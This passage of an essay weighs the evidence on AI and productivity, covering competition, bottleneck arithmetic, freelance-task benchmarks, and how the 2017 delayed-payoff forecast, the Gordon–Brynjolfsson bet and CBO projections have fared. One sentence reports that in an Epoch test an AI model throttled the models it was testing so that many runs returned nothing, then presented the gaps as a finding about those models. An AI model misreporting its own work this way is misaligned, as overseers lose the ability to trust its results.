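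In a contest, one side's gain is partly the other side's loss. If every applicant for a job uses AI to write a better letter, the company still hires one person and has more to read. In seven field experiments that Imas describes, AI chatbots for customer service raised sales by 16 percent. A shop that takes those sales from its rivals will lose much of the advantage when the rivals install chatbots too.

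Contests don't always cancel the gain. Two law firms that use AI to prepare the same documents in half the time both save money, unless they spend the extra time writing twice as many documents against each other. Better competition can also benefit customers. The number of new books tripled between 2022 and 2025, and their average quality fell. But Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel estimate that readers could eventually gain 25 to 50 percent more value from the market, because they have more good books to choose from.

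The evidence from app stores is less encouraging. Demirer and his colleagues found that developers were launching more apps in most of the four marketplaces they studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any marketplace. More of the new apps failed to attract even a small audience. If many of them are simply bad, the effort that went into those is wasted, though some of the gain is only delayed if people need time to discover the good ones.

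| Obstacle | Effect on the gain | Could it arrive later? |
|---|---|---|
| Slow steps in the same job | Mostly delays it | Yes, if firms reorganize or automate the slow step |
| Checking AI's work | Delays part of it | Yes, where AI becomes reliable enough |
| Saved time taken as leisure | Keeps it out of output | Only if employers turn the time into work |
| Low-value work | Cancels it | No |
| Contests between rivals | Cancels it when people compete harder | Mostly no |

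Slow steps, checking and perhaps leisure could be reasons to expect a surge in productivity, but low-value work and contests are not. Even if all the time that workers have already saved, 2.16 percent of hours, became useful output at once, output per hour would rise by only about 2 percent, roughly one ordinary year of growth. A boom lasting a decade would require people to use AI for far more of their work, AI to get much better, or firms to find new ways to operate. Experiments on single tasks can't measure the gains from reorganizing a firm, because they change nothing else about the firm.

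## Whether gains from past AI systems predict gains from later ones

Even if AI has done little for productivity so far, later systems could do much more. Productivity growth in one decade hardly predicts growth in the next, so national statistics can't show whether they will. That depends on how much later systems differ from those in use so far, and on whether better AI can overcome the obstacles that have limited the gains.

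### The age of the AI behind the figures

Productivity figures for 2025 mostly reflect tools that firms chose between 2023 and 2025. A bank that picked an AI assistant in early 2024 may have spent the rest of that year on security checks and training. Its output in 2025 then depended on a choice made when GPT-4 was one of the best models available. The more detailed evidence is older, since the Danish pay records and the latest detailed industry accounts both end in December 2024. Even the newest national figure, for July to September 2026, covers a period before Anthropic released its Fable 5.2 model in November.

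Software subscriptions reduce this delay, because the provider can replace the model without the customer doing anything. But people's habits don't automatically change when the model does. An employee who learned in 2024 to use a chatbot for polishing emails may still use it only for that, even if the current model could write a whole report.

### What AI agents can do with real freelance projects

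AI capabilities have changed a great deal over the same period. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tested AI agents on 240 projects that human professionals had already completed, mostly for clients on freelance platforms. The projects included jewellery designs, floor plans, animated advertisements and data analysis. The median project had taken the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200 (the mean cost was about $630). Each agent received the same brief and files as the professional, and human evaluators decided whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's.

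In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. Those projects were cheaper than average, so they made up only 1.2 percent of the total value. Many of the agents' failures were crude, such as delivering an eight-second video to a client who had asked for eight minutes.

Within eight months, Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 percent in November 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports about 21 percent for both Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score rose more than sixteenfold in just over a year, while year-over-year US productivity growth stayed between 2 and 3 percent.

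Better models explain only part of the rise. In the first round, the average attempt cost $2.34. For Fable 5, the Center for AI Safety allowed up to $150 and 24 hours per project, installed more than 30 professional programs, and added a second agent to criticize the first one's work. Businesses can also pay for longer attempts and better software, so the full rise is still relevant to productivity.

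A score of 41.3 percent doesn't mean AI can do 41.3 percent of remote work, because Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that require teamwork or conversations with the client, open-ended jobs, and work whose quality takes time to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking. They also left out most legal work, for privacy reasons. They dropped most content writing because AI could already do much of it, and this exclusion lowers the score instead of raising it.

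Even within office work, these projects are unusually easy to hand over, because the client has already written down what they want. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) concludes that the tasks in this index and two similar tests are too self-contained for high scores to show that AI can automate whole professions. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) describes Fable 5.2 as "almost" as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks people do on a computer, but points out that in most jobs, using a computer is one task among many.

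Results from an actual workplace are less impressive. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models work that Epoch AI's staff do and graded the results by the standards they apply to employees. The best two models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average, and a manager would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the output of the models it was testing so tightly that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a finding about those models. Newer models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, also fell short in Hong's later test.

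### Why gains could arrive suddenly

An AI system that does a job almost well enough may save very little, so steady improvement can produce a sudden gain. Suppose a freelancer charges $600 for a project, and an attempt by AI costs $150, including the client's time to check it. If the attempt fails, the client throws it away and hires the freelancer. The expected cost of trying AI first is

$150 + (1 − success rate) × $600

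which is lower than $600 only if the success rate is above 25 percent. The table uses the record score on the index at three points between October 2025 and November 2026.

| Success rate | Expected cost of trying AI first | Compared with hiring the freelancer |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $735 | $135 more |
| 15.8% | $655 | $55 more |
| 41.3% | $502 | $98 less |

The first sixfold improvement would have saved this client nothing. An economist who measured productivity at either of the first two success rates would have correctly found no benefit from AI, but would have been wrong to expect no benefit at the third.

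Real clients would reach this point at different times. For a $200 project, an attempt costing $150 would have to succeed 75 percent of the time. Clients could start using AI earlier if they can predict which projects it will handle well or can repair failed attempts cheaply. Clients also have to notice failures. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to come from was malformed, so a client who never opened the model would have paid for defective work.

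Epoch AI has already reached this point with basic chart-making. Hong and colleagues removed it from their test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates it.

### AI that does whole jobs

Much of the delay in productivity gains from earlier technologies came from reorganizing work around them. An AI that can do a whole job might need only the instructions a firm would have given a person. The projects in the Remote Labor Index come close to this, since the agents received the same briefs as the freelancers.

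Automation has usually affected particular tasks, so people could move to others. When electronic calculators replaced people who did arithmetic for a living, those people could retrain for work that calculators couldn't do. Mazeika and colleagues argue that an AI system able to do all current remote work would probably have general skills, and could also learn the jobs that displaced workers would retrain for. Past automation would then be a poor guide to the effects of such a system, because each earlier technology could do only what it was designed for.

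The argument is reasonable, but it depends on AI that does not yet exist. It is also stronger for jobs that firms already outsource. An in-house accountant knows which manager's figures need a second look and which customer always pays late, and probably nobody has written that down. Firms would have to record such things or give AI enough time and access to learn them, and either would be a kind of reorganization.

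### AI that speeds up research

Most inventions raise growth only while people are adopting them. If a chatbot eventually lets everyone do 5 percent more work, output rises by 5 percent once. An invention that makes research more productive, as the microscope did, can raise growth for much longer. Baily, Byrne and colleagues, in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (2026), call this an invention in the method of invention. They find suggestive evidence that generative AI is both an invention of this kind and a general-purpose technology.

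Suppose research adds 1 percent a year to output, and AI doubles the pace of research. Output would then be about 10 percent higher after ten years than it would have been without AI, and 34 percent higher after thirty. Very little of this gain would show in the first two or three years. The gain would also be smaller if discoveries became harder to make as researchers used up the easy ones.

Baily and colleagues describe several ways AI could help researchers, including filling in missing data, simulating drugs and materials before anyone makes them, and drafting grant applications. Their evidence that AI is already speeding up research is weaker. In 2023, about 60 public companies a quarter began mentioning AI alongside research or discovery in calls with investors, but a company can mention AI without its research getting any faster. The US patent office's index of AI patents rose 50 percent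 by 2019 and has stayed at that level, so the rise came before ChatGPT. AI patents are also evidence of research about AI, not of AI speeding up other research.

They also raise the possibility that generative AI relies on rules of thumb and can't discover underlying laws. That worry now looks weaker, at least in mathematics. *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites new proofs by AI systems, including one by an OpenAI model that disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. But mathematics is an especially favourable case, because proofs don't require laboratory work.

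They also caution that growth in recent decades already includes the benefits of earlier information technology, including older forms of machine learning, and that those benefits may be fading. If their contribution to annual growth fell by half a percentage point while generative AI added half a point, total growth would not change. AI could then be as useful as the technologies before it without measured productivity growth speeding up.

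### Obstacles outside the AI system

Better AI may not be able to remove obstacles outside the AI system. In their guide on AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still uses mid-20th-century technology even though failing to modernize it has obvious downsides. More capable AI would not by itself make the responsible institutions replace that technology.

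Liability is another such limit. A hospital can't pass the blame for a wrong diagnosis to a chatbot, so it may keep a doctor on every case even after the chatbot becomes more accurate. Physical work also takes time. If developing a drug takes four years of laboratory research and eight years of trials and approval, AI that finishes the laboratory research in a day cuts the total from twelve years to eight. Coordination can also be slow, because several organizations have to agree on a change before any of them benefits.

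Narayanan and Kapoor also repeatedly find that the steps AI speeds up are not the ones holding work back. Earlier software has already made many of those steps fast, while regulation and other outside constraints keep the others slow. This would help explain why large gains in experiments have led to small gains for firms. But their evidence comes from cases and conversations, which don't show how much of the economy the slow steps make up.

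### How slow steps limit output

Economists have modelled this problem more precisely. Suppose making a product takes ten hours of work, five on design and five on assembly. If AI makes design ten times faster, the product takes 5.5 hours and the same staff can make 1.8 times as many. If design becomes instantaneous, it takes five hours, and output doubles. No further improvement in AI can raise output again until somebody speeds up assembly. In general,

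output compared with before = 1 ÷ (1 − s + s/k)

where s is the share of the original working time that AI speeds up and k is how many times faster that part becomes.

| Share of work AI speeds up | Output if that part is 10 times faster | Output if that part takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 25% | 1.29 | 1.33 |
| 50% | 1.82 | 2 |
| 75% | 3.08 | 4 |
| 90% | 5.26 | 10 |
| 100% | 10 | No limit |

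In the upper rows, the quality of the AI hardly affects output. An AI system that does a tenth of the work ten times faster raises output almost as much as one that does it instantly. AI could therefore improve enormously between 2023 and 2026 with little effect on productivity.

The table also shows why small gains so far don't imply small gains later. Automating the first 10 percent of the work raises output by 11 percent, while going from 75 to 90 percent automated multiplies it by 2.5. If AI keeps taking over more steps, the largest gains come at the end, but if some steps can never be automated, output levels off. Early gains are little help in predicting which will happen, because they look the same in both cases while AI does only a small share of the work.

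Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones developed this idea for the whole economy in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). In their model, the steps that improve fastest become so cheap that their share of spending shrinks, and growth depends more and more on essential steps that are hard to improve, which Charles Jones calls weak links. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), he and Christopher Tonetti find that automation makes growth accelerate, but slowly, because people still do some of the essential work.

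Computer chips are a good example of weak links, because cheaper computing did not make up for everything else that businesses needed. Based on the graphics processor prices in Baily and colleagues, a unit of computing power became almost 60 times cheaper between 2007 and 2024, but US productivity grew by only about 1.5 percent a year for most of that period.

How much the slow steps limit output depends on how easily other work can make up for them, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. Suppose the economy has two equally important kinds of work, and AI supplies an unlimited amount of one while the other doesn't change.

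| Elasticity of substitution | Highest possible output (before AI = 1) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 16 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

An elasticity of 0.5 gives the same doubling as the design and assembly example. Raising it only to 0.8 makes the limit eight times higher, so economists who agree about what AI can do may still disagree about whether it will be transformative. The estimate of 0.25 from software development covers one industry over a short period. The elasticity for the whole economy could be higher over decades, since people can redesign products to need less of whatever is scarce.

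Growth can be very fast for a while even if the total gain in output is strictly limited. If output doubled over ten years, growth would be about 7 percentage points a year higher than otherwise, far more than any earlier general-purpose technology has added. Over forty years, the same doubling would add about 1.7 points a year, only slightly above the historical range. If a model assumes output can at most double, we also need to know how long the doubling takes to judge whether AI will be transformative.

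The same arithmetic applies to research. If experiments and trials that AI can't speed up take half of research time, doing the other half instantly would double the pace of research. If research adds 1 percent a year to output, doubling its pace would add one extra percentage point a year. Adding five extra points would require research to go six times faster, so AI would have to remove at least five sixths of the time it takes. AI could therefore cause explosive growth through science only if it did, or made unnecessary, most of the experimental work as well as the thinking.

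### Predictions about forecasting and persuasion

It will be years before anyone can use productivity totals to distinguish between these views, but some narrower predictions can already be tested. In their original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams using simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events. They argued that chance limits how accurate any forecast can be and that skilled people are already close to that limit. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

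*AI is Not Normal Technology* cites forecasting results from the Forecasting Research Institute. By the time the reply came out in 2026, language models had passed the median public forecaster but were about 20 percent behind the best human forecasters, known as superforecasters. That gap was roughly a year of progress at recent rates, and the institute extrapolated that the models would match superforecasters by mid-2027.

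The prediction was about trained people, so AI passing the median public forecaster doesn't contradict it. A tie with superforecasters wouldn't either, but a clear lead over them would. The extrapolation also assumes that progress will continue at the same pace, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect a ceiling that skilled people have almost reached.

On persuasion, *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites a 2025 study in which a version of GPT-4 that tailored its arguments to each person was more persuasive than people in most one-on-one debates. However, the prediction in *AI as Normal Technology* was about getting people to act against their own interests, and people can change their minds in a debate without giving anything up. That essay had already argued that even getting people to give a £20 bonus to charity was a poor test, because people often donate voluntarily. *AI is Not Normal Technology*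 quotes this passage but still describes the prediction as close to falsified, citing cases in which chatbots may have contributed to suicides. Those cases are serious, but they don't show whether AI is more persuasive than trained people.

Narayanan and Kapoor stated the condition in their original essay, so they can fairly rely on it. But it makes their claim much narrower than "AI can't beat experts at persuasion", and researchers could hardly test the narrower claim ethically. The broader expectation behind it, that AI can far surpass people at only a few mental tasks, looks weaker now that AI is producing new mathematical proofs.

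Neither prediction has much direct bearing on productivity. AI that only matches trained forecasters, for example, could still be valuable if it costs much less than they do.

### Evidence that could separate the views sooner

The freelance market offers a better test because AI agents' abilities there are already known. Mazeika and colleagues track how much the total cost of the projects in their study would fall if clients used the cheapest acceptable option for each one, whether a person or an AI. Economists could compare that potential saving with what clients actually pay.

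If AI can replace workers without much reorganization, prices for animation, 3D modelling and audio editing should soon fall relative to prices for tutoring and other work the agents can't do. If the agents' scores keep rising but clients still hire the same people at the same prices, something other than AI's ability is limiting its use. Lower prices might lead clients to order more, so researchers would need to track the number of projects as well as total spending.

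Comparing new and established firms would also help show whether companies must reorganize to benefit from AI agents. Baily and colleagues note that earlier forms of AI spread most in companies that had been highly digital since their founding, which had less to reorganize. If AI agents fit into existing jobs, older companies should gain almost as quickly as new ones. If new companies gain much faster, reorganization still matters, and national productivity will probably rise only as fast as new companies grow or older ones reorganize.

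## How the 2017 forecast of a delayed payoff has fared

When Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson forecast in 2017 that AI's gains would come after a delay, US productivity had been growing slowly for more than a decade. Growth has since recovered, as they predicted, but a forecast that it would return to its long-run average without any help from AI would also have been right.

### Four explanations for weak productivity

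By 2017, image-recognition systems had reached roughly human accuracy on a standard test, and investment in private AI companies had grown from $589 million in 2012 to more than $5 billion in 2016. Yet productivity was growing less than half as fast as in the computer boom. Brynjolfsson and colleagues considered four explanations for this mismatch. The last column of the table shows what each implies for later productivity figures.

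| Explanation | What it means | What should happen later |
|---|---|---|
| False hopes | AI will do less for the economy than people expect | Growth stays low |
| Mismeasurement | The gains exist, but statisticians miss them | Measured growth can stay low while people become better off |
| Concentrated gains | A few firms benefit, and others waste effort competing for the same gains | The best firms pull ahead while average growth stays low |
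| Implementation lags | Firms need years to build up the technology and reorganize around it | Growth rises once they have done so |

False hopes about technology had many precedents. Nuclear power never became too cheap to meter, and in 1967 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be largely solved within a generation. The three economists proposed a test of the false-hopes explanation. If it was right, productivity growth would never escape "its current doldrums", and the optimists would have to lower their expectations.

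The 2017 paper found some support for the explanation that AI's gains were going to a few firms. Two of the most profitable uses of AI at the time were automated trading and targeting online advertisements, where one company's profit is often another's loss. Productivity gaps between the best firms and the average had also widened. But the paper doubted that firms were wasting enough effort competing for these gains to cancel the benefits for the whole economy. Since then, workers' share of business output has fallen to 52.8 percent, the lowest since records began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Owners have therefore received a growing share of output, but average productivity growth has also risen, which this explanation did not predict.

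They rejected the idea that free apps and similar benefits were hiding a productivity boom. The J-curve they described in the same chapter also involves mismeasurement, but of investment.

They favoured implementation lags partly because this explanation allows engineers to be right that AI was improving quickly and economists to be right that it had not yet raised productivity. Reconciling the two views isn't evidence for lags, so most of their case rests on history.

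### The historical case for a delay

Computers reached their long-run share of business equipment, about 5 percent, in the late 1980s, more than 25 years after the invention of the integrated circuit. Around that time, Solow remarked that they did not show up in the productivity statistics. At least half of American factories still had no electric power in 1919, about thirty years after the shift to modern alternating current began. Online shopping made up 0.2 percent of retail sales in 1999 and took two decades to approach 10 percent.

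Individual companies also had to wait for the full payoff from information technology. Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt found in 2003 that the benefits of a firm's spending on it kept growing for about seven years. Firms installing large planning systems usually spent several times as much on training and redesigning their processes as on hardware and software.

All of these technologies eventually succeeded, which limits what we can learn from them about AI. In a sample of only successes, every slow start comes before a payoff. Fusion power and supersonic passenger jets had slow starts too. The three economists mention both as disappointments, but they don't estimate how often a promising technology transforms the economy.

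"Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox" also compared computers with the electric motor and the internal combustion engine. After those two technologies arrived, productivity grew slowly for about 25 years, quickly from 1915 to 1924, and slowly again until 1932. It then grew 2.7 percent a year from 1933 to 1940. Productivity had followed the same pattern with computers eighty years later, with a boom from 1995 to 2004 and then a slump, so AI might bring a second boom.

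The three economists warned that the earlier pattern might not repeat, and the second boom did not come on schedule. If the pattern had repeated exactly, productivity growth would have recovered around 2013 and averaged 2.7 percent until 2020. Instead, it stayed near 1.5 percent through the 2010s and picked up around mid-2022. The slump lasted about 18 years, compared with eight for the earlier one.

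Their statistical evidence has held up better. They had found that growth in one decade says almost nothing about growth in the next. The same regression can also produce a forecast:

growth in the next decade ≈ 1.95 + 0.086 × growth in the last decade

Productivity grew by 1.3 percent a year from 2005 to 2016, so the formula predicts 1.95 + 0.086 × 1.3, or about 2.1 percent a year, for the following decade. American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish* reports that growth averaged 2.0 percent a year from 2016 to mid-2026.

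The close match is partly luck, because the formula's margin of error is wide. The formula also doesn't include AI or any other technology. It predicts growth of about 2 percent after almost any decade, because that was the average after the Second World War. The recovery is therefore good evidence that the pessimists were wrong to assume the slump would continue, but it does little to show that AI ended it.

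### The 2017 scenarios

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also described how particular uses of AI might raise national productivity. In their first example, self-driving vehicles could raise it by 1.7 percent by replacing 2 million drivers. Nothing close to this has happened. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities, but people still drive the great majority of taxis, trucks and buses.

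The three economists expected some delay in the payoff from self-driving vehicles, because the engineers and factory workers needed to develop them could at first outnumber the drivers replaced. They also cited a much more cautious forecast by the economist Frank Levy, who expected the number of long-distance truck drivers to grow by about 2 percent between 2014 and 2024. He thought automation would eliminate only about 55,000 of those jobs.

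A second scenario concerned the 2.2 million people who worked in American call centres. Most callers ask variations on a few questions, so the three economists thought AI might handle 60 to 70 percent of calls. If call centres then needed 60 percent fewer workers, national productivity would rise by about 1 percent.

The best evidence on this comes from Brynjolfsson's later study with Li and Raymond, in which an AI assistant helped customer-support agents resolve 15 percent more issues per hour. At that rate, a call centre could handle the same calls with 13 percent fewer people. Applied to all 2.2 million workers, this would free about 290,000 people instead of 1.3 million, and raise national productivity by about 0.2 percent. Levy had forecast a similar effect, with 260,000 fewer customer-service jobs by 2024 than in official projections. The study tested an early assistant that advised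 human agents. Newer systems can handle some conversations alone, so the gain may now be larger.

Even an impressive technical result can have little effect on the national economy. A system from Google DeepMind cut the energy that a data centre used for cooling by 40 percent. American data centres spent about $2 billion a year on cooling, so the same saving at all of them would have been worth about $800 million a year, or about 0.004 percent of the US economy in 2017.

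Factories offered much more room for improvement, with output worth about $2.2 trillion a year. The three economists expected machine learning to help manufacturers forecast demand, maintain equipment and automate work with robots. But factories are not yet producing much more per hour. Manufacturing productivity fell by an average of 0.1 percent a year over roughly the past decade, according to the American Action Forum. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports growth of 0.5 percent a year since late 2019, which is better than in the previous business cycle but only about a quarter of the rate for nonfarm business as a whole.

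Together, the driver and call-centre scenarios would have added less than 0.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth, even if both had come true within ten years. Producing the 0.7-point pickup since the 2010s would take about five scenarios of that average size. The three economists stressed that these were only a few of the possible uses, and cited an estimate that existing technology could automate about 45 percent of the activities people are paid to do. But so far, their examples suggest that a technology can be ready, or nearly ready, for many years without employers using it on that scale.

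### Scoring the forecast claim by claim

The forecast combines four claims, and the evidence for them differs a great deal.

| Claim | Score at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Productivity growth would recover | Right |
| AI would be a cause | Not shown |
| The gains would take a long time | Plausible, but too vague to score properly |
| The gains would be large | Not so far |

On growth, the forecast passes the test that the three economists set. Decades of low growth would have been strong evidence that the hopes for AI were false, but a recovery doesn't show that they were justified, because growth can recover for many reasons.

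The claim about AI's role depends on which kind of AI we mean. The 2017 chapter, which came out five years before ChatGPT, was about machine learning that was good at recognizing images and speech and at making predictions from data. Andrew McAfee, who has written several books with Brynjolfsson, reports in a blog post, *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* (2026), that Rock thinks the national figures now probably show the effects of this older technology, and that generative AI is too young to have affected them.

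The timing gives Rock's view some support. Investment in AI companies took off between 2012 and 2016. If the gains peaked about seven years later, as they did with earlier information technology, the peak would fall between 2019 and 2023. Productivity growth picked up in mid-2022, within that range.

The size of the pickup is harder to explain. Output per hour is now about 3 percent higher than it would be if it had grown at its 2010s pace since mid-2022. Aldasoro and colleagues estimated that adopting AI made European firms 4 percent more productive. If American firms gained as much, explaining the whole 3 percent would require firms producing three quarters of the country's output to have adopted AI. Only about 5 percent of US firms were using AI in 2022. The largest companies used it far more than others, so AI users' share of output was higher than 5 percent, but probably still below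 three quarters.

Highfill and Samuels came close to testing Rock's idea. They ranked sectors by their AI use in 2018, before generative AI spread, and found no statistically significant link between AI use and faster growth. Their test could easily have missed a moderate effect, but timing alone is not enough evidence to credit AI that predates generative AI with most of the recovery.

The theory of a delayed payoff may also hold for a technology other than AI. Retail productivity has accelerated sharply since 2019, although few retailers use AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe how the internet could transform retail only after companies had built warehouses and delivery networks and customers had grown used to buying online. Some of retail's recent gains may be the late payoff from those changes. If so, the gains support their theory, but AI accounts for less of the productivity recovery.

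The three economists did not say how long AI's gains would take, and their precedents range from seven years within a firm to thirty for a whole industry. Counting from 2017, a payoff at any time between 2024 and 2047 would fit those precedents.

The 2017 forecast also did not include a figure for the size of the payoff. In the earlier booms used as comparisons for AI, productivity grew 2.7 to 2.8 percent a year. It has grown about 2.1 percent a year since late 2019, so the current recovery is smaller than either boom, even if AI caused all of it. Even growth at the rate of those booms would be well short of transformative.

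Brynjolfsson and Rock have a financial interest in these questions because they founded Workhelix, a company that helps businesses adopt AI, with McAfee and James Milin. McAfee discloses this in the same post, where he argues that leaders who fail to prepare for generative AI are making a serious mistake. He does not name Syverson, their coauthor on the 2017 forecast, as a founder. Syverson has been the most cautious of the three coauthors about AI's effect so far. This financial interest doesn't make the forecast wrong, and anyone can check the official productivity data. It matters more for claims that outsiders can't easily check, such as how much value companies are getting from reorganizing around AI.

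### The bet between Gordon and Brynjolfsson

Brynjolfsson has also bet Robert Gordon that productivity growth in private nonfarm business will average more than 1.8 percent a year from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. The bet, which Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025) describes as friendly, is registered on the website Long Bets.

Gordon thought the slow growth of recent decades might last. *The coming productivity growth* (2021) cites his observation that there was little growth before 1800 and that there might be little in the future. According to McAfee, Gordon also noted that productivity growth had averaged only 1.1 percent in the 2010s, so it would have to rise by more than 60 percent for Brynjolfsson to win. It would have to rise by only a fifth from Syverson's current figure for the 2010s, which is about 1.5 percent.

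Brynjolfsson is ahead. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, productivity grew an average of 2.1 percent a year from the last quarter of 2019 to the second quarter of 2026. Newsroom America reported that it grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter. Output per hour is now about 15.5 percent higher than at the end of 2019. Growth of 1.8 percent a year for ten years would raise it by 19.5 percent, so Brynjolfsson needs it to rise another 3.5 percent by the end of 2029, or about 1.1 percent a year, the same slow pace that Gordon gave for the 2010s.

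| Growth per year until the end of 2029 | Average for the decade | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1% (the latest four quarters) | 2.1% | Brynjolfsson |
| 1.5% (Syverson's figure for the 2010s) | 1.9% | Brynjolfsson |
| 1.1% (Gordon's figure for the 2010s) | 1.8% | Too close to call |
| 0.5% | 1.6% | Gordon |

These calculations start from the last quarter of 2019, as the official averages do. The bet could also be read as starting one quarter later, which would change the results slightly.

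Gordon could still win the bet. Productivity fell by 1.5 percent in 2022, and if it fell that much again, it would have to grow by about 2.2 percent a year for the rest of the decade for Gordon to lose.

Revisions to the data could also change the result, as they already have. In August 2025, investingLive's *US labor costs preliminary for Q2 1.6% versus 1.5% estimate* (2025) reported average growth since late 2019 of exactly 1.8 percent, which would not have been enough to win. The latest figures imply an average of about 2.1 percent for the same five and a half years. Without the revisions, the average since late 2019 would now be about 1.9 percent, and the bet would look much closer.

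### Why winning the bet would not show that AI raised productivity

The bet covers productivity growth from any cause. Its threshold of 1.8 percent a year is below the 2.1 percent that US productivity growth has averaged since 1947, so Brynjolfsson could win in a decade of slightly below-average growth.

Other forecasters expected about as much without generative AI. In January 2020, the Congressional Budget Office was predicting growth of about 1.8 percent a year, judging by Jason Furman's comparison with its forecast. Even Gordon expected the pandemic to help a little by pushing companies to digitize and reorganize, according to *The coming productivity growth*.

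Brynjolfsson would still be narrowly ahead without generative AI's possible contribution. Workers' own reports of the time they save imply that generative AI had raised productivity by about 1.7 percent by early 2026. Subtracting all of that, a generous estimate of generative AI's effect, still leaves growth averaging about 1.9 percent a year since late 2019. The calculation doesn't remove the effect of older machine learning, which nobody has measured well enough to subtract.

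A loss for Gordon would count against his view that growth had settled at a low rate, but a win for him wouldn't show that AI had failed. AI could add a substantial half a point a year to growth, and Gordon could still win if a recession or a trade war subtracted a full point.

The bet is on measured growth, so the J-curve makes its result even harder to interpret. If Brynjolfsson is right that the harvest phase has begun, official figures could soon overstate growth, which would help him win.

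### The Congressional Budget Office's two changes

The Congressional Budget Office makes long-range forecasts that Congress uses to plan the federal budget, and it has revised its productivity forecasts more than once. In 2016 it expected labour productivity to grow by 1.8 percent a year over the next ten years. In 2017 it lowered that to 1.5 percent. Over ten years, the lower rate would make the economy about 3 percent smaller, a difference of almost $600 billion at its 2017 size. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cited the cut as an example of pessimism about technology entering official planning.

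The CBO's cut to its productivity growth forecast, from 1.8 to 1.5 percent, now looks like a mistake, since productivity growth in nonfarm business has averaged about 2.0 percent since 2016. If the forecast covered the whole economy, the comparable figure would be a little lower, but probably still closer to 1.8 than to 1.5 percent. The CBO made the cut after a decade of slow growth, but the regressions in the 2017 chapter provided almost no reason to lower the forecast on that basis.

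In February 2026, the CBO added an assumption that AI would raise productivity. This partly follows the three economists' recommendation to study existing technologies and judge what they might do, instead of only projecting past growth forward. But the addition came after three years of strong growth, just as the cut came after years of weak growth. Forecasters risk counting AI twice if they raise their estimate of the underlying trend because of recent growth, which AI may have helped to produce, and then add a separate effect for AI.

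The assumption adds no new evidence about AI. The CBO has to put some number in its forecast, and zero would also have been an assumption.

### Whether a forecast without a date can fail

Critics can reasonably object that a forecast of a delayed payoff can never be proved wrong if it sets no limit on the delay. It fits weak growth, because the payoff may still be coming, as well as strong growth. The test for false hopes has the same problem, because nobody can observe that growth will "never" recover.

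But people can still lose confidence in an undated forecast if they had some idea of when it would come true. Suppose that in 2017 someone gave AI a 50 percent chance of eventually having a clear payoff, and thought that any payoff was equally likely to begin in each of the next 25 years. If it had not begun by the end of 2026, they should lower that chance to 39 percent. If it still had not begun, the chance should fall to 29 percent by the end of 2032, 17 percent by the end of 2037, and zero by the end of 2042. Someone who allowed 50 years would still be at 45 percent at the end of 2026. The forecast becomes unfalsifiable only if its supporters keep extending the period as it runs out.

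They could do this without noticing, because AI keeps changing. Someone could start the clock in 2012 for machine learning, then restart it in 2022 for generative AI and again for AI agents. Each restart sounds reasonable, since a new kind of AI does require new ways of working, and it would be unfair to judge AI only by the systems of 2017. But if every generation gets a fresh thirty years, weak figures can never count as evidence against any of them. A fair approach is to judge each generation on its own timetable and treat a disappointing result for one as a reason to expect somewhat less from the next.

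We can also test the idea of a lag before any national boom. If it is right, firms should be spending more on training and redesigning work. Those that combine AI with new ways of working should do better than those that only buy the software, as Brynjolfsson and others found with computers. Early adopters should eventually pull ahead of similar firms that adopted later. These patterns would be unlikely if AI were a false hope.

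The evidence on these predictions is mixed so far. The American factories that adopted industrial AI fit the theory, but many other companies do not seem to be making the investments that would bring a delayed return.

The most useful test for generative AI will come around 2030, when firms that seriously reorganized around it in 2023 will have had the seven years that earlier information technology needed for its benefits to peak. If they are no more productive by then than similar firms that did not reorganize, the history of computers will no longer be a good reason to keep expecting a delayed payoff.
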